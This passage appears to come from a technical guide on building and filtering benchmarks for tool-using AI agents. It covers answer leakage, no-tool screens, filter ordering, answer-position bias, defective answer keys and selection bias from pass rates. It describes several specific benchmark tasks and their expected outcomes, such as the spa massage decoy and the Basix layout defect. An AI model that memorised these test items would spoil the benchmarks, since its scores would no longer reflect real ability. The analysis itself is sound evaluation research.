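Using pairs doubles the number of attempts and lowers scores. If an agent passes each version 90% of the time, independently, it passes both 81% of the time. Reporting the individual scores next to the pair score makes the results easier to compare with those of other benchmarks.

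### Benchmarks that keep tasks with no calls

Some benchmarks deliberately include tasks that can be passed without acting. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of whether models produce correct function calls, has an irrelevance category in which none of the available functions suits the request. The correct response is to call nothing, so a model that always calls the closest match fails these tasks.

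*ToolFailBench* (2026) has 1,000 tasks in five professional domains. In each domain, 150 tasks require a tool and 50 are controls that don't. For each control, the benchmark stores the expected direct answer and checks whether the model avoided an unnecessary tool call. An agent that does nothing would not get credit for the answer, since it sends no reply. A model that calls a tool for every question would do well on the 750 tasks that require one but fail the check for unnecessary calls on the 250 controls.

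Passing these controls is weak evidence that a model will refuse requests that break a shop's policy. A model that looks up a fact it already knows wastes a little time and money, while an agent that cancels a shipped order breaks a rule.

*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) keeps tasks that the usual filters would count as broken. Of its 1,749 examples, 599 have requests that lack necessary details, 575 depend on unavailable tools, and 575 are complete. The benchmark measures both whether a model notices that something is missing and whether it solves the request.

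A filter for unsolved tasks would probably delete many of these examples, even though they work as their builder intended. They differ from accidental defects because the benchmark records what is missing and tests for the right response. For example, if Dana has two cards and asks for a refund to "my card", the golden calls could require the agent to ask which one.

*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to scoring. It converts seven public benchmarks into a common format with 6,163 conversations. In its main test, the model chooses from 20 tools, which always include the right ones, and scores 0 if it calls no tool.

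This makes sense for measuring whether a model picks the right tool when it needs one. But the scoring can't give credit for correctly calling no tool, so tasks that need no tool don't fit. The 8-billion-parameter model that Liang and colleagues trained scored 93.0% on their strict measure of tool choice in single-turn conversations. That score doesn't show how often the model would call a tool unnecessarily, or how it would respond if none of the 20 tools were suitable.

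### Keeping the answer out of the request

Unlike refusals, leaked answers rarely test anything useful, and builders can prevent many of them while generating the task. Leaks often happen because the generator has access to the whole database and copies a value from it into the request.

*E-Bench* addresses this by rewriting requests. Its generator, Claude Opus 4.7, works on a temporary copy of the database, where it can run queries and code. It chooses a change, makes it, and then describes the goal as a user would. The rewriting step keeps values that a user would naturally give, such as a playlist name or date range, and replaces values that came from the database with the rule that produces them. For example, one request is to add "the unavailable songs in my favorites", without a list of the songs or their number.

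The agent must then find every matching song through the ordinary tools, and the checker compares the resulting changes with the expected ones. The agent fails if it finds only some of the songs or adds too many.

Replacing a list of song IDs with a rule can introduce a different defect, because the rule might have more than one reasonable meaning. For example, "unavailable" could mean unavailable in the user's country or removed from the service. The builder should check that the rule still selects the same records as the list.

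All 323 tasks in *E-Bench* require a change to the database, so an agent that does nothing should fail every one. This means the benchmark has no tasks in which the agent should refuse the whole request. It penalizes unnecessary changes within a task, but it can't show whether an agent recognizes when it should make no changes.

### Searching for leaked answers

Builders can also search finished tasks for leaked answers. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built ToolBench-X, a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail or return misleading results but the agent can still recover the correct answer. They searched each candidate task's user prompt, tool descriptions and metadata, error messages and recovery hints for the reference answer. The search ignored differences in capitals, spaces, punctuation and units, and converted common number formats, so it would match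 "$38.50" in a request with "38.5" in the answer key.

Of 1,250 candidates, 1,196 passed the leakage check, so about 4% failed. These candidates had already passed a screening of 2,610 initial tasks, so the failure rate among raw generated tasks may have been different. Reviewers inspected the tasks that failed and revised, regenerated or removed them. After all the checks, the final benchmark has 1,106 tasks, including 110 that the researchers revised or regenerated.

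A text search misses answers that a model can work out. If Dana says that her lamp cost $35 plus 10% tax, a model can calculate $38.50 even though that number isn't in the request. A search can also flag tasks wrongly, because an answer such as "4" may appear in a prompt by coincidence. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check whether they could infer the answer without running the tools. Five reviewers spent a total of 800 hours on the benchmark's quality checks, which also covered problems other than leakage.

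A no-tool screen automates part of that work by having a model attempt the inference. It can catch the tax calculation, as well as facts that the model remembers, which a text search can't find. But a question that a small model can't answer from memory may be easy for a larger one, so a builder should use a model at least as capable as those the benchmark will test.

Lucky guesses can make this screen reject good tasks. Suppose a builder runs a model eight times without tools and deletes the task if any attempt is correct. A model that guesses at random will be right at least once 99.6% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and 90% of the time on a question with four equally likely options. The rule would delete nearly all such questions even if none contained a leak. Comparing the number of correct answers with what guessing would produce is fairer, but it is better to ask for something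 harder to guess, such as the amount of a refund instead of whether one is possible.

If a model can answer a task from memory, a builder can change the data instead of deleting the task. For its trap tasks, *ToolFailBench* stores both the value that the tool returns and the value a model has probably memorized. If the two differ, the answer shows which one the model used. In an invented example, a simulated company's database could name a fictional chief executive, while the model has memorized the name of the real one. The request should then make clear that it concerns the company's records, because a model that answers from memory despite an unexplained and apparently false tool result isn't necessarily making a mistake.

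## A measured case: 500 generated questions put through all three filters

ToolGate, a pipeline from September 2026, uses rules similar to ToolScale's, but its developers counted how many questions were lost at every step. It produces benchmark questions, not training data. They are simpler than Dana's task because each is a multiple-choice question with one correct number, with no customer and no database to change.

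### The questions and the models

The questions concern FEniCSx, open-source software for the finite-element method, which engineers use to calculate, for example, how a beam bends. They divide the beam into small cells and approximate the bending within each cell by a simple function. A ToolGate question asks for a number from such a calculation, sometimes to six decimal places, and gives four answers to choose from.

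GPT-5.5 writes each question along with a proposed answer and a script that calculates it. The script does the job of the golden calls. The generator also gets a record of how its recent questions fared, so that it can adjust. ToolGate keeps a question if it passes three gates:

- The script must run in FEniCSx and return the proposed answer.
- Models without tools must fail to answer it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus each get three short calls, and GPT-5.5 then tries the remaining questions at its medium reasoning setting.
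- A GPT-5.5 agent with access to FEniCSx must solve it within a time limit. The agent runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool.

GPT-5.5 therefore wrote the questions, ran the last no-tool screen and served as the reference solver.

### What each step removed

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | | 500 |
| Script reproduces the proposed answer | 22 | 478 |
| First short no-tool screen | 127 | 351 |
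| Second short no-tool screen | 95 | 256 |
| GPT-5.5 without tools, medium reasoning | 121 | 135 |
| GPT-5.5 agent with FEniCSx | 5 | 130 |
| Removal of exact duplicates | 2 | 128 |

Only 4% of the scripts failed the replay, but the no-tool screens removed 343 of the remaining 478 questions (72%). Stopping after the replay would have left a tool-use benchmark in which models could answer most of the questions without the tool.

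Lucky guesses probably account for some of those 343 rejections. If two correct answers out of three are enough to reject a question with four options, guessing alone would reject 16% of questions, or about 75 of the 478. The two models rejected more than that, so some of their correct answers were not guesses, but luck could still explain a large part of the total.

The agent solved 130 of the 135 questions at the last gate. Guessing would have solved about 34, so it cannot explain the result. Besides access to FEniCSx, the agent had a workspace and many turns in which to test and correct its work, while a model in the no-tool screens answered in a single call. ToolGate's developers acknowledge that the gap combines these advantages and does not measure the effect of the software alone. One way to separate them would be to give a no-tool agent the same workspace and number of turns, with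 ordinary Python but without FEniCSx.

The developers also note that some questions need a computer only because the answer has six decimal places, so these questions can be conceptually easy. The developers did not measure how hard people would find any of the questions.

### Why the cheap checks come first

Removing a question early saves running the later filters on it. ToolGate ran the medium-reasoning screen on 256 questions instead of 478, and the agent on only 135.

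Cheapest first is not always the best order, because a cheap filter that removes almost nothing saves very little. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove a better rule. If a filter costs *c* per item and an item passes it with probability *p*, the total cost is lowest when the filters run in increasing order of

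*c* / (1 − *p*)

which is the cost per rejected item. The proof compares two neighbouring filters, A and B. Running A first costs *c*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub> per item, because only the items that pass A reach B. Running B first costs *c*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>*c*<sub>A</sub>. The first sum is smaller exactly when A has the lower cost per rejected item, so swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order reduces the total.

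By this rule, ToolGate's agent should run last. It removed under 4% of the questions it saw, while the medium-reasoning screen removed 47%, so the agent would have to cost less than a thirteenth as much as that screen to justify running it earlier. The replay also removed few questions, but it has to run first because it checks the proposed answers, which the no-tool screens then compare with a model's answers.

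The rule assumes that filters reject items independently, but ToolGate's screens probably don't, since a question that is easy for one model is often easy for a stronger one. If GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning would have rejected all 222 questions that the short screens removed, the short screens changed only the cost. They required 829 short checks (478 plus 351) and avoided 222 medium-reasoning checks, so they saved money only if a medium-reasoning check cost more than 3.7 times as much as a short one.

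*CM2* (2026) describes a pipeline for training data that applies the same principle with a single model. GPT-5 reviews each sample twice at low, twice at medium and twice at high effort, and the pipeline discards the sample at the first objection. Stopping there saves the remaining reviews, but wrong objections accumulate. If each review wrongly objected to 5% of good samples, independently, six reviews would discard 26% of them. Lucky guesses accumulate in the same way across ToolGate's screens, because a lucky guess on any one screen can remove a question.

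The order of the filters can also affect which tasks are kept if one filter is unreliable. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from real sessions between programmers at Meta and a coding assistant. Their first pipeline ran each candidate test once, then had a model check whether the test was relevant to the code change. But a test could fail its single run because of a timeout or a crashed server. The second version skipped the single run and started with the relevance check. Both versions finished with repeated runs. From the same pool, the first version kept 108 tasks and the second kept 132. The gain may not come from the order alone, because the second version also dropped a step.

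### A favourite letter that looked like difficulty

ToolGate's first round of screening showed each question's options in a fixed order and labelled 260 questions as easy. When the developers shuffled the options and screened again, 191 of those questions (73%) were no longer labelled easy. In the first round, the screening model had often picked the letter it was biased towards, and that letter had often been correct.

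The error occurs only when the generator and the screening model happen to favour the same answer position. Suppose a generator puts the right answer under B in half of its questions, and a screening model that knows none of the answers always picks B. With a fixed order, the screen labels half of the questions easy and half hard, although all are equally hard for this model. Calling the model three times does not help, because it picks B each time. If the program shuffles the options before every call, the share labelled easy falls to the 16% expected from guessing.

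Generators do have such preferences. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write multiple-choice questions. Llama models tended to put the right answer under A and Gemini models under B or C, and nearly all the models used D too rarely. Asking for a balanced distribution helped, especially with larger models and those that reason before answering. None of the ten was an OpenAI model, so the study does not show where GPT-5.5 tends to put the right answer.

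For models that answer questions, the size of the position bias depends on the model and the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to each position on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. When models answered directly, without examples, accuracy varied by 15.3 points between positions for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Extended reasoning nearly eliminated the bias in one larger model.

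A favourite letter matters mainly when a model has to guess. Strong models know most of the answers on MMLU, so the 3.6-point gap there may understate the effect on ToolGate's questions, which are designed to make models guess and were screened by a model with reasoning switched off. Harder questions seem to produce a larger effect. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options in 48 graduate-level science questions, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini fell from 50% to 29%. With so few questions, the size of the drop is uncertain.

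The false labels may have done further damage in ToolGate, because the generator received the verdicts on its recent questions. If a sound question was labelled "too easy", the generator may then generate fewer questions on a good topic.

For the results in the table, the developers shuffled the options and graded the value a model chose, not the letter. Shuffling can't remove every clue. If a generator makes wrong options by doubling and halving the right answer, the options might be 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a model could learn to avoid the smallest and largest values in any order. The developers conclude that the generator has to vary whether the right answer is the smallest, the largest or in between. They also recommend publishing the scores of simple strategies that exploit such clues.

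### Agreement between GPT and Claude

Even with shuffled options, GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed on 167 of the 478 questions (35%). Both kept 256, which implies that both rejected only 55. One model rejected 127 questions in total and the other 150. If they had rejected questions at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 59% of the pool, compared with the 65% they did agree on.

So the label "hard without tools" depends heavily on which model does the screening. But some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Two models that guessed every answer would disagree on about 26% of questions under the two-out-of-three rule. Running the same model's screen twice would show how much of the 35% disagreement is due to chance.

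Success with the software carried over much better from one model to the other. The first round of screening yielded 212 questions that the GPT-5.5 agent solved, and Opus, also with tools, solved 209 of them. Without tools, one model answered only 37% or 43% of the questions the other answered, depending on which model is used as the baseline.

The near-total agreement between two companies' models is weaker evidence than it seems that the 212 answers are correct, partly because the questions were so similar. Of the 212, 147 asked about interpolation in Basix, the part of FEniCSx that defines the simple functions used on each cell, and 63 asked about deformed meshes in DOLFINx, the part that handles the division into cells. Only two questions fell outside these groups. The largest cluster of questions with very similar wording contained 66% of the 212.

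Removing exact duplicates does little about this, cutting the final set only from 130 questions to 128. ToolGate's generator receives feedback on which questions recently failed but no instruction to be original, so it can keep reusing a template that works. The developers suggest setting topic quotas, changing the example questions that guide the generator, and penalizing similarity to questions already accepted.

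### A defect in 97 of the 130 survivors

The developers audited the 130 questions that passed the filters and found the same kind of defect in 97 of them (75%). The defect concerned data layout, the order in which a program arranges numbers before passing them to a function. Five more cases were unresolved. The other 28 did not have this defect, but the audit did not establish that they were correct.

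The developers do not specify which function was involved, but the mistake would be easy to make in at least one place in Basix. To interpolate a function on a cell, a program multiplies the function's values at certain points by a matrix of weights. According to FEniCS's documentation page *basix.interpolation*, these values must be grouped by component, with all the horizontal values first and then all the vertical ones. Other functions in Basix return values grouped by point.

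Suppose the values are (1, 2) at the first point and (3, 4) at the second, and one row of weights is 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, which averages the horizontal values:

| Arrangement | Numbers passed on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By component (correct) | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 2 |
| By point | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 |

Both lists have four numbers, so the software accepts either one, and the wrong order produces a plausible answer without an error message.

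We can only infer how a question with this defect could pass all three gates. The replay would run the same script and get 1.5 again, which would show only that the solution's result is reproducible. The defect might even make the question more likely to pass the no-tool screens, because a model that worked out the correct value of 2 would be marked wrong and the question would appear hard.

The agent failed only five of the 135 questions that reached it, although it should have been the best safeguard because it wrote its own solution. Even if all five were defective questions that the agent answered correctly, it chose the wrong answer on at least 95% of the defective questions it saw.

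One likely reason is that GPT-5.5 both wrote the questions and tried to solve them. A model that misunderstands the layout when writing a script may misunderstand it again when solving the question. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a related effect in questions about medical images. Models that checked answers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even without being told its source. The comparison is loose because ToolGate's agent solved questions instead of checking answers.

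The options could also have led an agent to the wrong answer. An agent that calculated 2 and found only 0.75, 1.5, 3 and 6 on the list could have tried another arrangement, got 1.5 and chosen that. Without the options, it would have reported 2 and exposed the defect.

Using a solver from another company might not fix this. Opus solved nearly all of the 212 earlier questions, most of which were about Basix interpolation. If the defect was as common there, Opus must have chosen many of the same wrong answers. Other studies make this plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same company. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 science questions they both got wrong, compared with about five matches expected from their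 general preferences for certain answer letters.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

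If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. Gorbett and colleagues measured average error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, using verdicts read from the models' internal activations. At those correlations, both models would accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims, respectively. Using more accurate models would help more than pairing models from different families, which reduced shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and not at all when the verdicts were read a second way.

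The 97 defects are also not independent, because most of the questions follow two templates and a single misunderstanding could account for all of them. The 75% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often generated questions are wrong. ToolGate's results come from one family of generators and one piece of software, so another subject might produce far fewer defects, or different ones.

The developers propose adding a check for this specific defect, which they think is regular enough for a program to detect. For example, the check could run each script on a function with a known answer. If the values are (1, 2) at both points, the average horizontal value must be 1. A script with the correct layout passes the values in the order 1, 1, 2, 2 and returns 1, while one with the wrong layout passes them as 1, 2, 1, 2 and returns 1.5. A builder could run this test on every script with almost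 no effort, but only after someone had discovered that the layout was a problem.

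## How selecting by pass rate changes the difficulty of a benchmark

ToolGate's developers kept only questions that models got wrong without the software, and most of the questions they kept were defective. Many other benchmark builders select tasks by how often a model passes them, dropping the tasks it never passes, the tasks it passes easily, or both. The choice affects how hard the benchmark is, which models do well on it and how many of its tasks are defective.

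### One task, two pass rates

A pass rate describes a task and a solver together. In the collection of generated training tasks from Prime Intellect, each family has five tiers of increasing difficulty. Two models had these pass rates on the day-spa family:

| Tier | GPT-5-mini | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 55% | 66% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 22% |

GLM-5.1 is much stronger than GPT-5-mini across the whole collection, but it passed the tier 3 task far less often. It also passed tier 3 less often than tier 4. Prime Intellect reports 50 attempts for each model, but 50 attempts can't produce rates such as 75% and 35%, so GPT-5-mini's figures probably come from 20 attempts.

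The software around the model also affects the pass rate, as Li, He and colleagues showed by comparing direct and programmatic tool calls. A pass rate therefore means little unless the builder also reports the model, its software and the number of attempts.

### Ceilings and bands

A filter that removes unsolved tasks puts a ceiling on what a benchmark can measure. Suppose a pool has 800 valid tasks and the reference solver never passes 200 of them, so the filter leaves 600. A later model that passes those 600 but none of the others scores 100%, and so does a better model that passes all 800. On the full pool, they would score 75% and 100%.

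Until models reach its ceiling, the filtered benchmark can still show progress, because the reference solver may pass many of its tasks only occasionally. The number of tasks lost can also be small. In the generated benchmark by Keren and colleagues, there were only 15 tasks out of 278 (5%) that none of the agents tested solved, but those 15 are the only tasks on which a later model could succeed where all of these agents failed.

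The opposite filter drops tasks that a model passes easily. This leaves more room for scores to improve and avoids running tasks that every model passes. Combining the two filters keeps only tasks with intermediate pass rates.

Prime Intellect gave each tier its own band. GPT-5-mini attempted each candidate 20 times, and if its pass rate missed the band, the generator adjusted the task and tried again. The averages for the finished collection are:

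| Tier | Target band | GPT-5-mini | GLM-5.1 | Database records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80–100% | 92.8% | 96.1% | 10 |
| 1 | 60–80% | 75.7% | 92.8% | 23 |
| 2 | 40–60% | 60.1% | 89.5% | 240 |
| 3 | 20–40% | 40.7% | 86.3% | 323 |
| 4 | 0–20% | 25.1% | 79.2% | 437 |

Both models did worse as the tiers rose, but the hardest tier was much easier for GLM-5.1, which averaged 79% with a median of 98%, than for GPT-5-mini, which averaged 25%. Prime Intellect acknowledges that the collection offers GLM-5.1 little room to improve, and suggests building new tasks from the hardest tier and selecting them with a stronger model. The collection left more room for a weaker model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, whose average reward rose from 30% to about 70% when Prime Intellect trained it on tiers 1 to 4.

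GPT-5-mini's averages for the three hardest tiers are slightly above their bands, so some tasks in each of these tiers must have measured above the band. Prime Intellect does not explain why.

Li, He and colleagues kept tasks within a single wide band of pass rates, above 0% and below 80% in eight attempts at each of four database sizes. This removed 35 of the 250 candidates.

### Twenty attempts can put a task in the wrong band

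Suppose a solver passes a task half the time, and the builder wants tasks with pass rates between 20% and 40%. In 20 attempts, the solver has a 25% chance of passing between four and eight times, which would put the task in the band. If the builder can measure the unchanged task up to three times and accept it the first time it lands in the band, the chance rises to

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

Prime Intellect's generator changes a task before trying it again. But if the change doesn't affect the difficulty, as with a new customer name, the task gets another chance to pass the filter, just as if it had been retried unchanged.

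The damage depends on what the generator usually produces. If 90% of its tasks had a true pass rate of 50% and the other 10% had a true pass rate of 30%, about three-quarters of the tasks accepted on the first try would be the easier kind. The accepted tasks would have an average true pass rate of about 45%, above the band.

More attempts reduce the error. With 100 attempts instead of 20, the task with a 50% pass rate has only a 3% chance of landing in the band on one try, and 8% over three tries. A fix that needs fewer attempts is to select with 20, then make 20 fresh attempts at the accepted tasks and publish only the fresh results. Selection doesn't bias these results because they weren't used to choose the tasks. If the builder then drops more tasks because of the fresh results, the remaining tasks must be measured again.

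Re-measuring tasks after selection could produce averages slightly above the bands, like those in Prime Intellect's table. But Prime Intellect does not say whether its averages come from the attempts used to select the tasks or from later ones.

Chance matters even more with eight attempts. Li, He and colleagues required a pass rate above 0% and below 80% at all four sizes, which means between one and six passes at each size. If all 250 candidates had a true pass rate of 50% at every size, this rule would remove about 37 of them by chance. It removed 35, so many of those may not have been too easy or too hard.

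### Questions that had to defeat the models

The best-documented case of selecting questions that models fail is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI and described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). People wrote the questions, and answering them requires no tools, but the selection works the same way for agent tasks.

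Before submitting a question, its author had to test it on several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right. The best 550 questions earned prizes of $500 or $5,000. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met the requirement for model errors, and expert reviewers then chose among these.

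The same models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. The organisers attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. This is an example of the selection error, since some questions were included because a model happened to fail them during filtering.

A bigger problem is that a filter that keeps the questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because those keys mark correct answers as wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. If the models improve and can answer 95% of the sound questions, the share rises to about 51%. A separate check of the answers therefore becomes more important as models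 improve.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for researching scientific literature, reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post, quotes its finding that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the official answer in 29% of the text-only questions, give or take 3.7 points. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) divides the 321 questions into about 30% with contradicted answers, 50% with supported answers and 20% open to interpretation.

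One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases do not count it. It blamed such questions on the incentive to write questions that the models would get wrong, and noted that reviewers did not have to check an author's reasoning in full if doing so would take more than five minutes.

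In reply, the organisers estimated from their own audits that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public exam and about 18% in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Counting every question with a single dissenting reviewer would raise the 18% to 25%. They argued that one reviewer can easily miss an old paper or a basic concept, that some questions draw on their authors' hands-on research, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

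Different standards may explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%. FutureHouse relied partly on its own AI agent, while the organisers let question writers defend their questions. But even the organisers' lowest figure is a serious problem for an exam on which the best model scored 8.5% at release. Even a low error rate among the original submissions could have led to this result. About 3% across the 70,000 attempts would have been enough to produce 15.4%, if questions with wrong answer keys always passed the model screening and reviewers removed sound and faulty questions at equal rates.

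In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these defects contributed to the exam's apparent difficulty. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On questions where they corrected the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 7.9% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on the whole revised exam, so the repaired questions were easier for it than the average question. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when checking and repairing questions, which could have moved some answer keys towards those answers.

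Wrong golden calls or unfair tests in an agent task have the same effect as a wrong answer key. Consistent with this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited GitHub tasks and found flaws in 74% of the sampled tasks with no passes.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) shows how a builder can more safely select questions that models fail. It describes questions that at most three of five models could answer. Contributors had to write out a solution as well as an answer, and in several cases this led them to discover a mistake. After the evaluation, contributors reviewed their own questions again if no model had solved them, since these are the most likely to have defects.

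### Testing the model that chose the tasks

Selecting with one model also makes its later scores hard to compare with those of other models. Suppose models A and B each pass 60 of 100 tasks. Both pass 40 of them, A alone passes 20, B alone passes another 20, and neither passes the last 20. The builder filters the tasks with A:

| Tasks kept | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | 60% |
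| The 60 that A passes | 100% | 67% |
| The 40 that A fails | 0% | 50% |

A solvability filter biases the results in favour of the reference solver, and a filter for difficult tasks biases them against it. Running the models again would not remove this bias in the example, because each model always passes or always fails a given task.

Researchers studied this problem in older language tests, under the name adversarial filtering. SWAG (2018), a multiple-choice test of common sense, used a model to filter out easy examples, and its successor HellaSwag (2019) did the same with stronger models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared 18 filtering models on four datasets.

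AFLite is a filtering method that trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the data, using a model's internal representation of each example as input. It removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest.

Stronger filtering models produced harder tests. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of models also changed with the choice of filter. This may be partly noise, because the scores were so close together that a few examples could reorder the models.

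Phang and colleagues also found that models built on the same pretrained model as the filter did disproportionately badly. The filtered tests contained more of the examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison between models depended heavily on the most disputed answers.

A recent experiment with agents gives weaker evidence of a similar bias. Keren and colleagues generated 50 tasks for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. They then made the tasks harder, using Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as targets:

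| Agent | Target? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Yes | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | No | 84% | 54% |

The two targets lost an average of 32 points and the other two lost 27. Claude led before the change and DeepSeek-V4-Flash led after it. But each agent had only one run of 50 tasks, so a difference of five points is two or three tasks and could easily be due to chance.

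A builder can avoid most of this bias by using models that will not be ranked to select the tasks. If none of those models is strong enough, the builder can at least mark the scores of the models used for selection.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Two benchmarks with the same average score can be hard for very different reasons. Dana's task could become harder in any of these ways:

| Change | Example | What it tests | What can go wrong |
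|---|---|---|---|
| More steps | Dana also returns two other items and changes her address | Avoiding mistakes over a long task | Occasional tool failures add up |
| More data | Dana has 200 orders | Searching thoroughly | The tools may not return every record |
| Vaguer request | "Cancel the lamp" | Looking things up or asking | More than one outcome may fit |
| Decoy record | Dana has a second lamp order, already shipped | Checking the status | The decoy may also fit the request |
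| Needless precision | Dana wants the refund in euros to six decimal places | Access to a calculator | A simple task looks advanced |

Adding steps makes a task harder even if each step is easy. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes three steps without a mistake 94% of the time, but 11 steps only 80% of the time. Airline tasks in τ²-Bench average 2.8 golden calls, while the tasks Keren and colleagues generated to replace them average 11.4. Within the generated benchmark, agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on long tasks than on short ones.

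Some of the extra calls do little but lengthen the conversation. In one generated retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times. Looking up the list does not change the database, so an agent that skipped the repeated lookups could still pass.

Li, He and colleagues built databases that isolate the effect of more data. From the smallest version of a task to the largest, the number of database rows grows eightfold and the number of files that can grow increases fourfold. The request, tools and checker stay the same, so a fall in the pass rate cannot come from new ambiguity in the wording, although the added data could create a second record that fits the request.

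Vague requests are riskier. In tier 2 of Prime Intellect's day-spa family, Olivia wants "a gentle massage, nothing too hard on the pressure". GLM-5.1 failed about a third of the time, usually because it booked a medium-pressure massage when the checker required light pressure. Prime Intellect attributes these failures to the model relying on its general knowledge instead of the database. But a person could reasonably think medium pressure is not "too hard", so some of these failures may be false negatives, which the pass rate doesn't distinguish from real failures.

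Tier 4 of the same family has a fairer decoy. Mia is pregnant and asks for soft pressure, "nothing intense at all". The shop sells a Prenatal Massage, which sounds ideal but has medium pressure, while its Couples Massage has light pressure. An agent that reads the records can find the better match, and Mia's wording gives it a stronger reason to prefer light pressure.

The ToolGate questions that ask for six decimal places are examples of needless precision.

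### How much of a lower score is real difficulty

Keren and colleagues used several of these methods at once. In single attempts, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.72 to 0.94 on a corrected version of τ²-Bench and 0.34 to 0.61 on the generated tasks. The paper's headline ranges, 0.82 to 0.94 and 0.28 to 0.61, slightly overstate the drop. The first omits an airline score of 0.72, and the 0.28 in the second is the share of airline tasks that the agent passed in all three attempts.

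The fall also varied widely between agents. With Gemini-3-Flash as the simulated customer, the scores were:

| Domain | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.72 → 0.64 |
| Retail | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.67 → 0.54 |
| Telecom | 0.90 → 0.55 | 0.55 → 0.44 | 0.81 → 0.72 |

These differences help separate hard tasks from impossible ones. Impossible tasks would lower every agent's score, but on the airline tasks Claude lost only 8 points while Gemini-3-Flash lost 38. Unless the valid new tasks were easier for Claude than the old ones, impossible tasks can explain only a small part of Gemini's drop. Ambiguous tasks are harder to rule out, because one model may guess the expected outcome more often than another.

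The validity checks by Keren and colleagues also suggest that defects are not the main cause. If half of the generated retail tasks were invalid, and the check with partial hints was as accurate on them as on hand-written retail tasks, about 21% of the tasks it accepted would be invalid. Even if Gemini-3-Flash failed all of those, its retail score would drop from 0.88 to about 0.70, still well above 0.44. However, the hand-written test set had only nine invalid retail tasks, so the check's true error rate could be much higher.

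The check is also weakest where the tasks became harder. After validating a basic version of each task, Keren and colleagues had a model add decoy records and make the customer vaguer and less cooperative, but kept the golden calls the same. Suppose Dana now asks to cancel "my lamp order" and the database has two pending lamp orders. A hint that includes order number 5117 would hide the ambiguity.

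Keren and colleagues' manual review has a similar gap. They report reviewing only the 15 tasks that agents never solved, so they could have missed ambiguous tasks, which agents usually pass some of the time.

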